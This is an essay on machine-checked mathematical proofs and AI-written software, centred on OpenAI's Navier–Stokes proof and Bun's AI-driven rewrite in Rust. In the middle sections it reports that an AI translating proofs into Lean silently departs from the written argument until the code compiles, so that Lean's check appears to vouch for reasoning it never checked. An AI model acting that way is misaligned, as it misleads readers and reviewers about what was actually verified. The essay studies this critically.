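The kernel accepts a step only if it follows by one of a fixed set of rules. If the user wrote 2(*j* × *k*) in the third step, the kernel would reject it. The law of arithmetic has its own proof from simpler results, and so on down to the axioms, which the system accepts without proof. Other parts of the program can search for steps or fill in routine ones. Mistakes there do no harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

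A person who accepts a formal proof has to trust the proof checker's kernel, the axioms and the wording of the theorem, but does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

In the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, according to Mereja, a news aggregator. But a kernel is small enough for experts to examine, each proof it checks is another test of it, and people can run a proof through a second checker, as they did with the Riemann proof.

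A bad axiom can make the check worthless. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, wrote out the statement of the classification in Lean without its proof. To skip the proofs he needed for this, he added an axiom, named "omitted", that makes any statement count as proved. This was sensible for his purpose, but someone could use the same axiom to prove that 1 = 2. Readers of a formal proof should therefore check which axioms it uses, which Lean can list.

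The wording is harder to check. If the user's definition had allowed *k* to be a fraction, then 3 would be even, because 3 = 2 × 1.5. The kernel would still accept her theorem, but the theorem would now be about all whole numbers instead of even ones. Nie and colleagues, who use AI to translate published mathematics into Lean, tested ten passages, and only six translations were correct before review. The risk is greater for theorems that need more definitions. The Kepler conjecture needs only a few, but a formal statement of the classification has to define every family and all 26 sporadic groups, and a person has to compare each definition with the intended one.

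This is still far less than the *Annals* referees had to judge. Flyspeck finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. It checked a reworked version of the proof, and by 2010 Hales and his colleagues had also published corrections to the original. The project used two proof assistants, Isabelle and HOL Light. Isabelle checked one large list of cases, and HOL Light took the result as an assumption, so someone who understood both programs still had to make sure that it meant the same thing in each.

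The four-colour theorem had gone through the same kind of check in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that included the computer calculation. His team then spent six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, the part of the classification with no second human proof, and finished in 2012. Formalising the rest by hand looked hopeless. Van Doorn told Spektrum in 2025 that one page of a textbook proof takes days or even weeks to formalise. At a week per page and 50 weeks a year, 10,000 pages would take 200 years of work. AI has made formalisation much faster. By August 2026 Nie and colleagues had formalised major parts of the classification in about seven months and had found missing conditions and incorrect statements in the published sources.

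### What a proof is for

Suppose a proof assistant had checked the whole classification, and the four experts then retired. Nobody would need them to confirm that the list was complete, but would anything still be lost?

William Thurston, a leading geometer of his time, gave a reason to think so in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994). He held that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way of doing it. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. People wanted to understand why four colours are enough, and they could not learn that from a long computer check.

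Thurston's main evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. Some told him they were advising students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought there was still plenty to do, but his papers had recorded results without explaining to outsiders the thinking behind them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he spent more time explaining his ideas, even though this delayed some proofs, and the field grew.

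Solomon complained to Scientific American that most people treat the classification of finite simple groups as a black box. They have still used it with great success. Aschbacher wrote in 2004 that virtually none of the major problems in finite group theory that were open before 1980 remained open. Mathematicians typically reduce a problem about all finite groups to one about simple groups, then work through the list. They can do this without knowing why the list is complete, though Aschbacher pointed out that they need to know a lot about the groups on it.

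Understanding the proof is more useful for problems that the theorem does not cover. Since the classification, Aschbacher and others have been trying to classify fusion systems, which are more abstract structures that resemble groups. The list of simple groups is not enough for this, because at least one family of simple fusion systems does not come from any group. Solomon reports that for fusion systems of even type, mathematicians can use almost the same methods as in the newer work on simple groups. Someone who knew only that a computer had verified the classification would not know those methods.

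## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of 2026: checked by a machine before people understood it

Mathematicians understood the strategies behind the computer proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture years before anyone checked those proofs with a proof assistant. With the Navier–Stokes proof, the machine check came first. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof assistant Lean had already accepted a formal version of the proof, but mathematicians who tried to read the written version learned very little from it.

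### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid with velocity *u*. The right side gives its causes: differences in the pressure *p*, the viscosity *ν* (internal friction, which evens out differences in speed), and any outside force *f*, such as a propeller's.

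Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. It might develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot do this, so a singularity in the equations has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes. But it would show that the equations can stop describing the fluid.

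The official problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle it. According to statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). According to C and D, a smooth outside force can make the flow break down in each of those settings. OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D. In its solution the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite, yet its speed becomes infinite at a definite moment. This would be easy to achieve with a force that also became infinite. Keeping the force smooth is hard because the other terms in the equation all grow without limit near the singularity and have to cancel almost exactly. The result leaves A and B open, as *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out, so nobody yet knows whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

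The singularity forms in a vortex that spins faster as it shrinks. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, give formulas that show how its energy can stay finite. If the core of the vortex has radius *λ*, its length is roughly *λ* too, and its speed is roughly 1/*λ*. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the energy in the core is proportional to

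*λ*³ × (1/*λ*)² = *λ*.

When the core has shrunk to a tenth of its radius, it spins about ten times as fast but holds only about a tenth of the energy. The exact scaling differs slightly from these figures, which gradually makes the core longer relative to its width, a shape OpenAI compares to spaghetti.

### Eighty-eight hours and 10,000 agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it found the proof. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that others had solved two of the prize problems. They set a new, unreleased model to work on all the open ones, running many copies of it as agents in groups. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. The researchers asked some groups to prove A or B and others C or D.

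Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce and check the Lean version.

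The agents generated about 130 billion tokens of text while solving the problem. If a token is three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 700 years to read it all. But a proof must be complete without an account of how it was found, so mathematicians could ignore that text and concentrate on the 166-page manuscript.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same family of problems with Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admits. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they published it, and acknowledges that the two were first to solve a version of the Euler problem with an outside force.

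### Believed, but hardly understood

OpenAI had announced a theorem, the claim that a smooth force can make a fluid break down, and two proofs of it. The written proof is a 166-page manuscript in English and ordinary mathematical notation. The Lean proof is the formal version.

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code had compiled as expected, meaning that Lean accepted it. On that basis, he said, mathematicians seemed to agree that the theorem was correct. People still had to check that the theorem in the code matched the one Clay had asked about, but the statement is only a few lines long and uses standard ideas such as derivatives and integrals.

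In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Gómez-Serrano said of the written proof, "The paper is not written for humans." He complained that it did not explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how an idea in one place fed into another. James Maynard of Oxford also found it very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. A reader who can check each line but cannot tell the important steps from the routine ones cannot say how changing a step would affect the proof.

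NPR's headline is slightly too harsh, since people had learned that the theorem was true, and other mathematicians soon used it. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) take any smooth flow and make the fluid still in a small region. They shrink OpenAI's vortex and place it there, so that the two flows do not affect each other. The resulting flow is very close to the original but breaks down by a chosen time. For this construction, they need to know that OpenAI's flow stays within a bounded region, but not how its singularity forms. Group theorists use the list of simple groups in much the same way.

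### Four derivatives on paper, five in Lean

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean check did not show that the written proof was correct, because the Lean proof is not a faithful translation of it. They accept that the check supports the theorem, and they do not claim to have found a mistake in the manuscript.

They illustrate the problem with a small theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factors this expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the expression equals 1, but the product equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean, it found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Anyone who assumed the code was a translation of the argument would have concluded that the false argument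 was sound.

An AI that translates a proof into Lean keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but not whether it follows the original argument, so the AI can correct a mistake in that argument or use another method without the reader noticing.

The Lean code differs from the Navier–Stokes manuscript at Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns a function *F*, defined on a square whose opposite edges are joined, and a second function *G*, whose rate of change in a certain direction is *F*. Finding *G* means undoing a derivative, which can make small ripples in *F* much larger, so the lemma states how smooth *F* must be. To bound the first *m* derivatives of *G*, the manuscript requires a bound on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires a bound on the first *m* + 5.

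To see where these numbers come from, think of *F* as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Suppose we have a bound on *m* + *s* derivatives of *F*. Then:

- A wave of frequency *r* in *F* has a size of at most about 1/*r*^(*m*+*s*).
- Undoing the derivative can multiply it by about *r*.
- Taking *m* derivatives of the result multiplies it by about *r*^*m*.

The wave therefore contributes at most about *r*^*m* × *r* × 1/*r*^(*m*+*s*) = 1/*r*^(*s*−1). In two dimensions there are about *r* waves with a frequency close to *r*, so together they contribute about 1/*r*^(*s*−2). The bound on *G* works only if the sum of these contributions over all frequencies is finite.

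| Extra derivatives of *F* | Contribution of waves with frequency near *r* | Sum for *r* = 1, 2, 3, … |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/*r* | Infinite |
| 4, as in the manuscript | 1/*r*² | Finite |
| 5, as in the Lean proof | 1/*r*³ | Finite |

By this reasoning four derivatives are enough, so the lemma in the manuscript looks correct. The Lean theorem is weaker because it requires a smoother *F*. This does not affect the main result, which the Lean proof reaches using five derivatives. But the Lean code does not prove the estimate printed in the manuscript, so a successful Lean check would not have revealed an error in the claim that four are enough.

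Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a later step that shows two solutions must be the same. In that step, the manuscript and the code prove different bounds on the effect of pressure, using substantially different methods.

The theorem needs only one correct proof, so if the Lean proof is complete, the theorem holds whether or not the code follows the manuscript. Bastounis and colleagues do not deny this. But where the two differ, someone who wants to learn from the manuscript or borrow one of its lemmas would be relying on an argument that Lean had not checked. According to *Self-similar swirl*, referees had not checked it either as of 12 September.

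Mistakes in such manuscripts are a realistic worry. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on leading AI models, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof after OSVerify found an error in it. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repair, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. Several reviews by similar models may all miss the same mistake.

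Bastounis and colleagues also make a more general claim, that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. One difficulty is that a definition can be empty, meaning that nothing satisfies it. Suppose a book defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such *n*, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. A faithful translator would stop and report the problem. But Lean's library assigns the value 0 to the "smallest member" of an empty set of natural numbers, so a translation can compile and go on to prove things about a number that the book never defined. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Deciding whether definitions of this sort are empty is, in general, harder than the halting problem.

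This limit applies to a translator that must handle every possible text. It does not prevent a person or an AI from translating one proof faithfully. It also does not explain the two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, where the Lean code took a different route.

Mistranslation does more damage when it affects the statement of a theorem. In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. One Lean user examined a book in which Meta counted 56 percent of the target statements as done, and reported that none of them was accurate. The Navier–Stokes theorem is safer because it is a single famous statement that many mathematicians have a reason to inspect. A wrong statement in a library of thousands may go unnoticed until other results depend on it.

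### More proofs than people can digest

Terence Tao was warning about the gap between proving a result and understanding it before OpenAI's announcement. At a symposium at Stanford, he argued that mathematicians needed to look beyond whether AI can generate and verify proofs. He spoke of "proof digestion", which The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* describes as streamlining a proof, explaining it to others and connecting it to earlier work. He also identified an "incentive gap", where mathematicians generally get more credit for proving a theorem than for explaining someone else's proof. Lei and Ren, who set out to make OpenAI's proof readable, state at the start of their paper that they claim no original mathematical contribution.

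In July, Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that mathematicians needed to start asking philosophical questions about the goals and values of their field, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He tried out several statements of the goal. MBI Deep Dives' *From an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance* quotes the fifth, which included solving problems and verifying the solutions, but also communicating them clearly and having other mathematicians digest them and build them into the theory of the field. He supported it with Thurston's view that mathematicians succeed when they help people to understand.

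The Navier–Stokes announcement turned this into a public dispute. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Maynard, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding, and warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

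Their fear depends partly on why mathematicians work on famous problems. In an interview quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Tao called such problems "lighthouses" because they attract the efforts of many scientists. People who spend years on a hard problem often develop methods that are useful elsewhere, even if they never solve it. If an AI solves the problem first, they may stop before finding those methods. But the AI's proof may contain new methods of its own, which people can use once somebody has explained them. Which effect is stronger will depend on how much of that explaining people do.

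The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, was more concerned with reliability. It warned that automated techniques can produce plausible but wrong arguments, and that this applies to formal proofs too, because it is difficult to translate between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. Bastounis and colleagues cite this passage, which describes the problem they went on to find in the Navier–Stokes code.

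OpenAI responded to the medallists on 21 September by setting up an independent advisory group to help review and communicate new results. Its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new results.

About two weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a guide to some of the methods in them, notes that some manuscripts run to 170 or 200 pages and that none has been through ordinary peer review. OpenAI's own catalogue of the formal proofs gives their review status as "unchecked". Some of the manuscripts are closely related, so the number of separate discoveries is smaller than 722. Even so, if a specialist needed a month to digest each one, the whole set would take

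722 / 12 ≈ 60 years

of work. The guide offers short descriptions to help readers decide where to begin, and leaves the question of correctness to others. The Navier–Stokes proof attracted careful readers because of the fame of the problem, but most of these manuscripts will have to compete for them.

### Who could explain the proof by December

Lei and Ren, both at Fudan University in Shanghai, released the first part of their version in September and completed it in November with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). The two papers run to more than 280 pages, much longer than OpenAI's manuscript, because they keep the detailed calculations and also explain how the parts of the proof fit together.

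Lei and Ren's explanation begins with the shrinking vortex, which does not quite satisfy the equations by itself. The fluid in a ring around the core needs an extra push to stay on course, and this push grows without limit as the vortex shrinks. The outside force has to stay smooth, so it cannot supply the push. The fluid's own motion has to supply it, through small, rapid ripples that they call pulses.

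Ripples can do this even though their velocity averages zero. Suppose the velocity towards or away from the centre and the velocity around the centre both vary like cos *x*, which averages zero. The momentum the ripple carries outwards depends on their product, cos² *x*, which is never negative and averages 1/2. The ripple therefore moves momentum steadily from one distance to another. Lei and Ren adjust the strength of the pulses until this transfer provides the missing push.

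Neighbouring layers of the vortex move at different speeds, and this shear strengthens a pulse before viscosity damps it. Pulses that grow and fade in this way can push only in certain directions, which form a cone. The first paper is largely about designing a vortex whose missing push lies inside that cone. The pulses leave smaller errors, which Lei and Ren reduce through repeated corrections. The remaining outside force fades so quickly as the singularity approaches that it stays smooth.

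Gómez-Serrano had found this missing from the manuscript. A reader can now explain why the vortex needs its particular shape and what would go wrong with another one. If the vortex needed a push that lay outside the cone, strengthening the initial pulses would not help. Multiplying a pulse's velocity by *a* multiplies the momentum it carries by *a*², which can make the push larger but cannot reverse it.

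Lei and Ren also changed parts of the proof. They use the pulses to match all of the missing push at once, whereas OpenAI's version matches only its main part at that stage. They also reconstruct the pressure less often and add a simpler model of the innermost part of the vortex. Making such changes would be hard without understanding what the original steps were for. By December 2026, at least two mathematicians could apparently explain the proof, although their papers are preprints and the description "readable and accessible" is their own. Their version is the closest thing to an independent check of the written argument, though it does not verify every line of OpenAI's text.

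Other specialists have begun to examine how far the method extends. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) analyses the single point where OpenAI's flow breaks down. Lei and Ren describe a result of this kind, by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, in which certain nearly symmetrical flows stay smooth if the outside force is analytic in space. An analytic function is more constrained than a smooth one, because its values in any small region determine it everywhere else. The breakdown may therefore depend on the force being smooth but not analytic.

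A clearer account also helps people judge what the proof owes to earlier work. On the day of the announcement, Quanta reported that OpenAI and Buckmaster's team had both relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Their method combines an infinite sequence of layers, each with finer detail than the last. Lei and Ren list this method among related constructions but distinguish it from OpenAI's, in which the pulses supply momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks.

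According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute has described the problem as apparently settled but said it will need time to evaluate the work and assign credit. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it. Even if a suitable journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement, Clay could not have considered it for the prize before September 2028. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money.

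Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, and eventually better models of turbulence and the lift on an aircraft's wing. Lei and Ren have explained how a carefully designed force can produce one kind of singularity. It is still unclear whether their pulses will help with the flows that engineers care about, or with the open question about fluids with no external force acting on them.

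## Programs written by AI: when no developer has read the code

Mathematicians could take three months to explain OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof because the delay didn't disrupt anyone's work. But companies usually start using a program as soon as it passes its tests, and someone may have to repair or change it the next day. If an AI wrote the program, perhaps nobody knows how it works.

Early in 2026 three well-known figures in software argued about this on LinkedIn, and Lorin Hochstein collected their posts on his blog, Surfing Complexity. Simon Wardley thinks it is dangerous to build things without understanding how they work. He accepts that an executive may never look at the code, because a chain of other people do. The chief technology officer can read it, the managers used to write it, and senior developers review what junior ones write. Companies often struggle to recover this understanding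 for an old program, but Wardley says they still can. He argues that when developers accept code from an AI without understanding it, they delegate comprehension itself, and there is no longer a chain of people who understand the code.

Bruce Perens, a veteran of the open-source movement, replies in effect that this has already happened. As Hochstein summarises him, modern processors and operating systems are so complex that many developers have badly mistaken ideas about how they work. For example, a programmer may assume that a processor always carries out instructions in the order she wrote them, but many processors don't. Adam Jacob, who co-founded the software company Chef, thinks AI is too useful to go away and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

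Hochstein considers all three correct. Perens is right that developers get by with a poor understanding of the layers beneath their code. But the processor's designers know when it reorders instructions, and they publish rules that programmers can follow, so in his example the understanding is divided among people. Jacob's claim needs evidence about both benefits and risks, and one of Hochstein's readers asked how anyone could know that it was true. Wardley is right that someone has to be able to recover an understanding of a program when it fails. A large project from May 2026 offers some evidence about how often AI-written code leaves nobody able to do so.

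### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a set of tools for running and building programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that makes programmers release memory themselves once the program has finished with it. If they release it too early, the program may crash, and if they forget, the program uses more and more memory. Bun kept having both problems. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

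*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He and his employer had an interest in the project's success, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

He first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and had it write up the results as a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he ran up to 64 copies of the model at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

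One reviewer found code that compiled and looked plausible but released a connection's memory immediately after calling a library to close the connection. The library closes connections a moment after the call, so it would have used memory the program had already released.

At first none of the translated program worked. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests. After 11 days every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

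| Check | What it covered | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | Every line, for errors such as misuse of memory | Valid code that does the wrong thing, and some memory errors in sections marked "unsafe" |
| Bun's existing tests | About 60,000 tests on Linux, with 1.4 million individual checks | Behaviour that no test tries |
| AI reviewers | Every line | Mistakes that both reviewers overlook |
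| Sumner's own reading | The guide, samples of the AI reviews and much of the code beside the original | Whatever he did not read |

Sumner cannot have read all of it before merging. At 400 lines an hour, reading day and night for 11 days, he would have finished

11 × 24 × 400 = 105,600 lines,

or about a tenth. He argues that he didn't need to, because the translation follows the original so closely that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust.

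That argument is good to the extent that people understood the Zig code. But in August Sumner wrote that six months earlier, before the port, most proposed changes to Bun already came from people prompting Claude. Piirainen, a Bun user, quotes this in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, along with Sumner's remark that most changes now came from "Claude prompting Claude". Piirainen counted about 15,800 contributions in one month from the project's bot and 790 from Sumner. The team may have read the earlier AI-written changes carefully, but reading such changes has become much harder since.

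### Faults that the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version but failed in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. Most of the failures came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a line of code that checks whether something is true. Bun's Zig assertions run in every version of the program, but the Rust command that replaced them runs only in the versions Bun's developers use, not in the one released to users. One of these assertions also added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while someone edits it. Without that line, some users' pages stopped updating properly, though the same code worked in the developers' versions.

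In another case, the AI wrote 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit. A comment beside the number marked it as a placeholder. A test on a small project could not reveal the mistake, but a person who read the comment might have asked whether anyone had replaced the number.

A third fault involved text stored as two bytes per character. When a file had one byte left over, the old code ignored it, but the new code crashed. No test checked that Bun ignored the byte. As with the impurity in Fogbank, people had relied on something the old version did without recording that it mattered.

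Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to Sumner's reliance on tests. The same tests had failed to catch the bugs that Sumner gave as his reason for leaving Zig, so Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust them to check a million unreviewed lines. Sumner could reply that this time the tests were meant to show that the new version behaved like the old one, and that Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors they had missed. This answers part of the objection, but the 19 faults were differences in behaviour, which the tests were supposed to find.

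The port nevertheless worked well enough for wide use. In July Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files from the new Bun inside it. At the hosting company Prisma, the old version of Bun still counted dead database connections as live after a paused machine resumed, so new requests waited forever. Prisma tested the Rust version against the failures it had seen and began using it.

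The stable release came on 20 August, six weeks after the date Sumner had first announced. According to the team's release posts, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed 202 issues in September and *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) fixed another 166 in October. These totals are weak evidence of the port's quality, because they also include faults that existed before the port.

### Why passing tests is not the same as being understood

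Suppose a developer asks an AI for a function that identifies leap years, and tests it on 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes every test, but wrongly identifies 2100 as a leap year. More tests would help, but developers can rarely test every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

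Tests therefore sample a program's behaviour, and they catch different mistakes from those found by reading the code. Someone who knows the calendar can read the leap-year function and see that it gets most century years wrong, without testing any of them. But reading can miss mistakes too, as with the assertion in Bun, which looked right to anyone who did not know how the Rust command behaved.

A developer who changes a program may also need to know why it works as it does, which a test may not show. For example, an online shop might cancel an order if the bank has not confirmed payment within 30 seconds, and a test might check that the program waits that long. If a developer shortens the wait to 10 seconds, the test will fail, but the failure shows only that the wait has changed, which she already knew. Whether the change is safe depends on the reason for the 30 seconds. If the bank sometimes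 takes 25 seconds to confirm, the shop will start cancelling orders that customers have paid for. If someone picked 30 because it was a round number, 10 may be fine.

An aircraft engineer could trace such a number back to a requirement. If an AI wrote the shop's code and nobody recorded a reason, the developer has to find one herself. Prisma could adopt Bun without knowing such reasons because it only wanted to run the program, but Bun's maintainers need to know them whenever they change something.

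### More code for each reviewer

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can read and comment on before it becomes part of the program. The colleague may find mistakes and also learns how the new code works, so at least two people know it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this practice at a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

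The company reached its target after ten months. The average developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Not all of this increase was due to AI. The main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that using AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The gain was clear in newer code but small and statistically uncertain in code from before 2022. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

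| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests at the company, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as much to review. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start, and 32 percent of them, or about 99, had no human reviewer. Code that no colleague had examined was arriving about nine times as fast. Some developers may have read every line before submitting it, but the review records cannot show this.

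He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures cover short periods, miss many defects, and do not show whether the code will be hard to change later. The researchers cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI help, and a study in which AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code. Because the evidence is mixed, they leave open how much a person must understand before code ships.

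Other projects report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little previous responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This is worrying because these contributors are the least likely to know why the existing code is written as it is.

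### Learning a library with an AI's help

Developers can take over code that an AI wrote only if some of them can read it and find its faults. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using AI affects how people learn these skills. They recruited 52 mostly junior developers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

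The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the others averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. The figures come from Anthropic's summary of its own study.

| How participants used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
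|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The groups are too small to show that asking for explanations protected their learning, and people who were already better programmers may have been more likely to ask. The quiz came immediately after the task, so it did not measure what anyone would remember months later, or whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. The experiment does show that working code at the end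 of a task is poor evidence that a new developer understands it.

### Asking the AI to explain or rewrite the code

A defender of AI-written software can reply that nobody needs to understand a program in advance, because an AI can explain it when needed, or write a new one if the explanation doesn't help. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of HashiCorp, drew a similar lesson from Bun. According to Willison (2026), he said that Bun could now be in almost any language "in roughly a week or two" and that Rust itself was expendable.

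Rewriting works best when the new version can be checked against something, such as Bun's old code and large set of tests. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, also stresses that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the program very well. If no one at the online shop still knew the reason for its 30-second wait, a rewrite could copy the unexplained number or change it by accident, as happened with Bun's 2,048.

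Even people who dislike AI may come to depend on it for this work. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller*, a Russian news report, describes efforts by a group of enthusiasts to continue the Zig version. The developer of Buz, one of these projects, opposes the use of AI but plans to clean up the old code with it because he thinks nobody could sort through about 600,000 lines by hand. He hopes to maintain the program without AI afterwards.

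Explaining code could help more than rewriting it, provided the explanations are true. Wardley doubts that they are, and says AI systems only produce plausible-sounding accounts of code they have already written. The developer at the online shop can test some of these accounts. If the AI says that a 10-second wait would cancel paid orders, she can make the change in a copy of the program, simulate a bank that takes 25 seconds, and see whether paid orders are cancelled. She can also check the bank's documentation to see whether it is ever that slow. If it is, she has the good reason she needs to keep the 30 seconds, even if that reason played no part in the AI's original choice.

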